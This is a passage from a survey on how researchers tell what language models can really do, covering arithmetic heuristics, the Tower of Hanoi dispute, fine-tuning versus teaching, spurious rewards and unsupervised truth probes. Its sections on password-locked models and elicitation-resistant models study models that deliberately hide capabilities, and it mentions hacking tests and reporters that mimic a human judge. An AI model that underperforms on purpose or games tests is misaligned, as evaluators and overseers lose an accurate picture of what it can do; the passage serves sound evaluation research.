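Looking inside a model can show why it errs on familiar sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorized answers. Each heuristic is a simple pattern that a few neurons, the small computing units in a layer, respond to. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more probable. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each heuristic makes some answers slightly more probable, and together they usually make the right answer the most probable, which is 158 in this example.

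To test this explanation, they turned off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem. Accuracy fell far more than when they turned off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. They also found that problems the model got wrong had plenty of matching heuristics, but these gave the correct answer slightly less support in total than in problems it got right.

Millière and Rathkopf proposed asking whether a failure comes from the same parts of the model that explain its successes or from some other part. Here, the same heuristics produce right and wrong answers in the same way. By this criterion, the errors are a real limit of the model's competence, not interference with a hidden ability to add. For the same reason, it would be misleading to call them slips.

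Nikankin and colleagues searched for the relevant parts of the model using only problems it had solved, which should have made a proper addition algorithm easier to find if there was one. They found heuristics anyway, which makes the result more convincing. They note that they defined the types of pattern themselves, and that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. The prompts also left no room for written steps, so a model that works through a sum in writing may use a more systematic method.

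Memorized answers can also hide a general method, as in Millière and Rathkopf's example of mechanistic interference. The experiment behind it comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. The trained networks turn each number into a rotation around a circle, combine the two rotations, and read off where they end. For each candidate answer c, the network computes terms of this form and adds them up over several frequencies w:

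cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. At wrong answers the terms tend to cancel out.

The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, until accuracy there rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. The circular method was in place before this jump, but it was hampered by what *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls "noise" from the memorized answers.

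At this stage, success on familiar inputs would have revealed little about the general method, because the network got its training pairs right partly from memory. It is also unclear which inputs count as familiar, since the untrained pairs used the same 113 numbers as the training pairs. The network was perfect on the exact pairs it had seen, but it failed on many new pairs of numbers it had seen.

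It is unusually easy to attribute a rule in this case. An evaluator can test all 12,769 pairs, so a function that agrees with modular addition on all of them can't differ from it elsewhere. Ordinary addition has infinitely many pairs, so no evaluator can test them all. Nanda and colleagues also understood the hidden method largely because they had analyzed fully trained networks that added correctly. If they had stopped training early, they would have had much less reason to look for a circle.

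### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at 7 or 8 disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.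 Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 15-disk solution would need over 300,000 tokens, against a limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. This is a good objection to scoring the largest puzzles, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those with more than 12 disks. But an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. Stopping early would only cut the list of moves short, so it doesn't explain why the first wrong move in 8-disk puzzles typically came around move 40 or 50.

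Lawsen also found that some items had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted every response to those items as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them. They point out that the models mostly failed with as few as three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves, so their main finding didn't depend on the impossible items.

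Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The two results are compatible because they support different claims about task success. The models could write a program for the puzzle but couldn't reliably carry out its steps in text. Calling only one of these "solving the Tower of Hanoi" means choosing what the test should measure, as with counting in the alphabet puzzles.

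Some of the apparent suddenness comes from the puzzle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the chance of a mistake on each move stays constant, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. A model that solved the puzzle 90% of the time at one size would solve it about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time as the next five disks were added. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is no more likely to make a mistake on any given move.

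Other results suggest that a constant slip rate isn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the chance of a slip were the same at every move, adding disks wouldn't bring the first mistake forward. The model may have approached the bigger puzzle differently. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to rule out random token choices. It still failed at 8 disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling. But there is only one standard 8-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero the model should give the same answer every time, so this amounts to one failure. Temperature zero also doesn't remove the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise before the program picks a token.

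Raju and Netrapalli ran their own version with 10 disks, asking for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels to prevent recall of a memorized solution and supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk. Under this rule, the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number's binary form, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, in line with their formula. Because the rule left nothing to work out, they attribute the collapse to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. This assumes that the models followed the rule, which Barman and colleagues' results with Qwen3-32B make doubtful.

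Newer models have had trouble with long puzzles too. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It attributes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to solutions too long for a model to keep track of the disks. These results are from April 2026, so they don't show how models released later that year would do. A model that can run its own program doesn't have this difficulty with long solutions.

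*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to find which part of the task goes wrong. The model receives the optimal strategy and must write the position of the disks after every move, so an evaluator can tell whether it chose a wrong move or chose the right move and then wrote the wrong position. In one condition, the model receives only the current position and must give one move and the new position, and a program then starts it afresh on the next step. This turns one long puzzle into many short ones that are about equally familiar. If a model succeeds only in this condition, it can choose and apply single moves, but it can be said to solve the whole puzzle only together with the program that passes the position from one step to the next.

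## Fine-tuning: revealing a capability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no known prompt does, but it changes the model's weights, so some of the abilities an evaluator finds afterward may have come from the fine-tuning itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which presented Codex, a model for writing computer programs, nevertheless includes fine-tuning in its definition of capability. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. One sufficient condition is that the model performs the task after prompting, after fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, or after some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". Another is that the model can do a second task that requires the first.

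OpenAI's researchers used the definition to argue that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could. Codex produced more bugs when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code, so they considered it capable of better. They also had to show that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. For this, they assumed that fine-tuning could easily make it recognize an instruction to write correct code.

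We can't use the quoted phrase to decide whether a particular round of fine-tuning counts, because we would first need to know which capabilities were latent. The limit on data avoids this problem, but it is very loose. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model that processed about 3.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of its training. A thousandth of that is 3.9 billion tokens, or tens of thousands of books. The next 5 billion tokens, from a mixture with more task-focused material, raised the model's score on newly generated school arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 13.5%. This was a small amount of data by the Codex standard, but it very likely taught the model something.

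In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) exclude fine-tuning from their definition of a capability. They identify a model with the function its weights compute, and so treat a fine-tuned model as a second model. They see no principled alternative, since fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts with the same weights. If the second model needs very little additional computation to succeed, that is indirect evidence that the first already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

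The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much the model learned from it. Training on four examples a hundred times takes about as much computation as training on 400 different examples once, but the 400 can contain up to a hundred times as much information about the task. To find out whether fine-tuning supplied the answers, an evaluator should measure the information in the labels.

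### What a few hundred labels can carry

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees spread evenly over four offices, with no pattern in who works where. An evaluator asks a language model where each employee works, to be answered with a letter from A to D. The model gets 25% right, the same as guessing. The evaluator then fine-tunes it on the correct letters for 300 employees and tests it on the other 9,700.

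The model's weights may already contain the whole directory but not which letter stands for which office. There are only 24 ways to match four letters to four offices, so the model lacks log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, which a handful of examples will supply. If the directory was never in its training data, it lacks 2 bits per employee, or 20,000 bits. The 300 labels contain at most 600 bits, all about people who are not in the test. A model that scores 90% on the other 9,700 employees after this training must have had most of the directory in its weights beforehand. The same reasoning applied to the prompts about birthplaces.

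This argument is convincing for a large body of unconnected facts, but less so for rules. A few lines of text can explain how to add by carrying, so 300 solved sums could in principle specify the procedure. A comparison with untrained networks helps a little. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 sums to train small transformers to add three-digit numbers, so a model that learns this from 20 sums must have started with some advantage over those networks. But that advantage may only be an ability to learn quickly. Someone who plays a lot of card games can likewise pick up a new one in three rounds.

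Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model takes from its labels. Imagine that Alice has the questions and correct labels, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the labels in order, using a code in which a label costs −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p. After each label, both train their copies of the model on it, so Bob ends up with the same fine-tuned model as Alice. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of the labels minus the cost of sending equally many new ones with the finished model:

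EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on label i just before it trains on that label, and L is the finished model's average loss per label on new questions. The difference estimates how much information the model has absorbed from the labels that also helps with new questions. The table applies the formula to three made-up cases with 300 four-way questions. All three models start by guessing, so their initial loss is 2 bits per label.

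| Course of fine-tuning | Cost of the 300 labels | Cost of 300 new labels afterward | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches on after 5 labels | 39.5 bits | 30 bits | 9.5 bits |
| Improves steadily over all 300 | 315 bits | 30 bits | 285 bits |
| Learns nothing that helps with new questions | 600 bits | 600 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models predict equally well both before and after fine-tuning, so their scores wouldn't show that one learned thirty times as much from the labels as the other.

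According to Donoway and colleagues, a single example can provide much of the information a model needs to choose among things it can already do. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which. Teaching many separate facts takes far more examples. If an evaluator draws training examples at random from a directory of 10,000 employees, it will take about 98,000 draws on average before every employee has come up.

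They therefore expect that as the training set grows, EDL per example will fall steadily if fine-tuning elicits a capability, and rise at first if it teaches one. They report that experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, among others, showed both patterns. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then fine-tuned it on a task that needed the skill. This earlier training cut the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Learning the format can obscure these patterns, so they advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

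*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much new information training can add in another way, by training only a few parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, which is too few for the company directory but plenty for matching letters to offices.

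These methods still use an answer key, but they also limit how much of the result the key could have supplied, so the evaluator no longer has to assume that the model already had the ability. However, no natural threshold in bits separates eliciting from teaching, and EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues add that EDL doesn't show how the model makes its better predictions. A model that has picked up a shortcut can have the same EDL as one that has learned a general method.

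### Models with a known hidden capability

An evaluator can check whether fine-tuning recovers hidden capabilities by trying it on models that are known to have them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that do a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise do about as badly as a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what each model can do. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of that score came back.

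They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to put a French–English dictionary in the prompt. On this definition, as on Harding and Sharadin's, success after fine-tuning is evidence that the original model had the capability, but it isn't part of what having the capability means. The password lets the researchers check whether that evidence is reliable.

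The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. On the first three, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and using 512 recovered little more than using four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from a complete solution than from the single letter of a multiple-choice answer, and that a complete solution is harder to memorize.

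The number of examples is therefore misleading on its own. An evaluator who allowed at most ten would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge it demonstrably had on MMLU. It would be fairer to allow the same number of bits of information on every task. A page of code can contain far more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so even a single demonstration of code could teach the model a fair amount.

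The best evidence that fine-tuning revealed the capability comes from training on demonstrations that covered only part of the test. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the other areas as fully as fine-tuning on all of them. On MMLU, fine-tuning on questions from one group of subjects also raised scores in other groups, though by varying amounts. It could even unlock a subject that the researchers had locked with a different password. Answers about one subject are unlikely to contain many facts about another, so the model must already have known most of those facts.

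Poor demonstrations gave worse results, no matter how many there were. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their scores with the password. In the task of explaining bugs, even fine-tuning on the reference answers left a large gap, which almost disappeared when the demonstrations came from the same source as the answers the model had learned to give with the password. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model would have no such source. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes the related point that a model might do better with strategies unlike any human's than by imitating human demonstrations.

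Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training models without demonstrations, only rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs if the model's answers without the password were already good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It failed for models that initially produced random tokens, even though they also did well with the password.

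In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with other elicitation methods, using password-locked models and a second kind that resists elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the more resistant kind, so an evaluator who relied on prompting would have underestimated what the model could do. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the necessary access.

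### Rewards that contain no answers

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards and good demonstrations can each teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself, or just make familiar behavior more likely, so the type of training does not determine which happens. The comparisons of base and trained models at many samples were also unable to fully separate the two effects. The trained models had learned from rewards for correct answers, so whatever they gained may have come from the answer key.

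Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took the correct answers away. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with reinforcement learning and tested it on MATH-500. Its score rose even when the rewards had little or nothing to do with correctness:

| Basis of the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
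| Format of the response | 13.8 |

The random rewards matter most for the circularity objection. Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of the question and the response contains no information about which responses are correct. Replacing the answer key with a different one would not change the training at all. Any correct answers the model gives afterward must therefore come from its weights and the information in the questions. The rewards for incorrect answers are a less clean case, because someone has to know the right answer to be sure that another one is wrong.

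Random rewards can still push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its old value. If the limit is 20% of the old value, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 2% once it reaches about 2.4%, but a token that starts at 85% never hits the limit because a 20% increase would put it above 100%. The researchers argue that clipping therefore favors habits the model already has. In Qwen's case, one such habit was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to correlate with correct answers.

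A prompt with no useful content achieved nearly as much. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same research group reports that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat an ordinary prompt with a few solved examples, which requires no training. This is a good objection to the claim that the training improved Qwen's reasoning, but it supports the claim that the model could already answer the questions.

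### Skill or stored answers

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that random rewards improved Llama and OLMo-2 models little or made them worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. It also describes a test of whether Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%.

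*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concluded that Qwen's gains came mainly from memorized test problems. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced consistent improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as well, but none in Llama or OLMo. It also found that the trained Qwen2.5 model improved only slightly on LiveMathBench, whose problems had not leaked into its training data. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributed this small gain to elicitation, such as a more standard layout for solutions.

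*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains all the gains. It reports that the datasets used for its own training runs are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses possible contamination from the training problems, but not from the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. It proposes that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the experiments differed in their prompts, models and clipping.

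Both sides can agree that random rewards brought out something already in Qwen's weights, but they disagree about whether it was mathematical skill or memorized solutions. Improvement without correct labels can't settle this, because a model doesn't need labels to recite what it has memorized. An evaluator still needs new problems to find out whether the model can solve such problems in general, just as testing Kevin would require vases he hadn't seen before.

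Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic questions for different versions of OLMo-2. For a version from early in training, neither correct nor random rewards raised the average score by more than half a point. At the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After the further 5 billion tokens of training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from 13.5%. In another experiment, they trained two versions on the same responses and random rewards, and the later version gained more, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation.

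They also trained a slightly later version on prompts in which random tokens replaced the math question. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. Since the training contained neither questions nor answers, the instruction seems to have steered the model toward something it had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been only a more reliable way of producing answers.

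The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. An evaluator who keeps the best run is using the answer key to choose it, much like one who keeps the best prompt. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most 3 bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic, so a high score on new problems still shows that the ability was easy to elicit. A low score shows very little, because the effect of random rewards varies widely between versions of the model. Over twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

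### When nobody knows the answer in advance

Experiments with planted capabilities can justify using fine-tuning to test an unfamiliar model, but the strength of that justification depends on how similar the cases are. Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences. The password that unlocks a planted capability is a simple switch, whereas a natural capability may stay hidden for more complicated reasons. The hidden behavior may also be unusually prominent in their models because they deliberately trained it in. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning.

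Researchers often use narrow fine-tuning to build models with known properties. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity, which simple tools can read. If natural capabilities leave fainter traces, a method that works on planted capabilities may miss natural ones.

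These differences weaken conclusions drawn from failed fine-tuning much more than those drawn from successful fine-tuning. Suppose half of the models under test have a certain capability, and fine-tuning succeeds on 90% of those that have it and 10% of those that don't. The chance that a model had the capability is then 90% after a success and 10% after a failure. Now suppose natural capabilities are harder to recover than planted ones, so that fine-tuning succeeds on only 50% of the models that have them. The chance after a success falls only to 83%, but the chance after a failure rises to 36%. Evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that a model already had a capability when a little fine-tuning works, but they should hesitate to conclude that the capability is missing when it doesn't.

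The 10% figure for false successes also needs evidence, and password-locked models can't provide it, because they all have the capability. The early version of OLMo-2 is more useful. It gained almost nothing from the same correct rewards that later raised the score by 79.5 points, so those rewards couldn't teach arithmetic to just any model. But the early version was probably worse at learning in general. A fairer comparison would use two models that learn equally well and differ only in whether they have the capability. The experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught a skill beforehand comes closest to this.

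Even a perfect result with a planted capability would support only a claim about task success. Suppose the model, when given the password, computed quus, which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57. If the experimenters tested only numbers below 57, they could report that fine-tuning had recovered 100% of the model's ability to add.

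## Consistency in place of correct answers

Most of the methods described so far use correct answers to choose a prompt, score samples or train the model. An evaluator can't do that with questions nobody knows how to answer. Researchers have therefore looked for a property that a model's knowledge should have whatever the right answers are. The obvious candidate is consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

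Much of this work examines a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether it is true. Training a probe does not change the model's weights.

### Probes that learn from correct answers

Researchers usually train a probe on labeled examples. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this to find out whether models store more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

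K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K depends on which scores are used to compute it. External scores use only token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of outputting "correct" when asked to check it. Internal scores can also use activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

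One of their questions is which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked to check each answer, the model ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

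The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Each model generated 1,000 sampled answers per question. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. Letting the probe choose among the samples gave 23.7% correct answers, only slightly more than the 21.2% from always taking the most probable token. The figure would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list, but adding it requires the answer key.

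The probe learned from 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Those labels contained no information about who wrote the books in the test, so that information must have come from the model. But the labels determined what the probe learned to detect. Gekhman and colleagues wanted to train it on facts the model knew, since otherwise it might learn to detect whether the model knows an answer at all, rather than which answer is right. They assumed that a model knows a fact if its most probable output is correct, so they used a rough behavioral test of knowledge to build a more sensitive one.

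This procedure is legitimate if the probe learned to detect correctness, but it could have learned something easier, such as a preference for names in standard form. In training, the right answers matched the reference answers word for word, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd names. A probe that preferred standard names would have an advantage whenever the researchers added the reference answer to the list. The researchers could check for this by adding a wrong name in standard form that the model had also never generated, and seeing how often the probe ranked it first.

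*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) shows why it matters to control for item difficulty. It used probes to predict when a model would fail to name something. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor than the probe, so the probe was poor evidence that the model had any special information about itself. Difficulty can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues in the same way, because they compared answers to the same question, which held difficulty constant.

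### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a model share. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has five steps:

1. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two versions, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair.
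2. The model processes both versions, and the researcher records its activations.
3. The researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Otherwise, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. A probe turns each version's activations into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make the loss below as small as possible on average.
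5. To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and reads a result above one half as "yes".

The loss for one pair is:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half. For the statements "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", some possible probabilities have these losses:

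| p for "Yes" | p for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, although cats are mammals only in the first. The loss can be used to separate the statements into two groups, but not to tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

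They tested CCS on ten sets of questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Scoring CCS by the better of its two readings uses only one bit from the answer key. With 400 test questions, choosing the better reading would raise the score of random labels from 50% to about 52%. The activations must therefore have contained most of the information behind the 71.2%.

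CCS also seemed to withstand misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before the question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. They found that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

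### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve this kind of consistency by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, not only truth. For example, the probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the probe would output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version. For questions with an odd number of letters, it would do the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The same construction gives zero loss for every possible set of yes-or-no answers, and 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets.

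Kripke's skeptic uses the same kind of argument when he lists functions that fit all the sums a woman has ever done. Negation consistency is an even weaker constraint than her past sums. Her sums rule out any function that gives 56 for 23 and 34, whereas negation consistency allows either answer to any single question. Something other than consistency has to determine which of the consistent features is knowledge.

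Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show which feature a probe will find in practice. A simple probe may be unable to find many of the possible features, and training might happen to favor truth. They therefore ran experiments with movie reviews and the language model Chinchilla. When they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest, CCS and two simpler methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did CCS in many of its runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point.

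In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods recovered Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about them was present, but something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues note that the other probes may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion, rather than the opinion itself.

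Another experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, she sorted texts by topic correctly but always mislabeled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

More consistency requirements might remove the influence of "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would remove Alice's. Representing what different people believe can help a model predict text written by many people, and those beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, while a "human simulator" reports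 what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. If the judge is consistent, a consistency test can't distinguish them.

One possible fix is to remove distracting features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. This could remove the difference between "Banana" and "Shed", but the next most prominent feature still may not be knowledge.

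### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence across a whole set of labels rather than within single pairs. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labeled examples D the score:

U(D) = α × (sum over all examples of log P(label | question, all other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

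The first part, called mutual predictability, is high when a base model can predict each label from all the others. The number α sets how much this counts relative to contradictions. Researchers supply the rules for what counts as a contradiction, such as that A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without such rules, the method can end up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

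They illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

The rule against contradictions leaves four ways to label the claims, including one that reverses every sensible judgment. Mutual predictability is highest when the second and fourth are labeled true, because the model has learned how people use the word "harmless". The CCS loss could not distinguish a set of labels from its reverse.

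No computer can try every set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step, starting with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most probable given the others, and resolves any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change but sometimes keeps it, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. It keeps such changes less often as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

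Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The tasks were to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception was true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The scores are percentages correct:

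| Task | CCS | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
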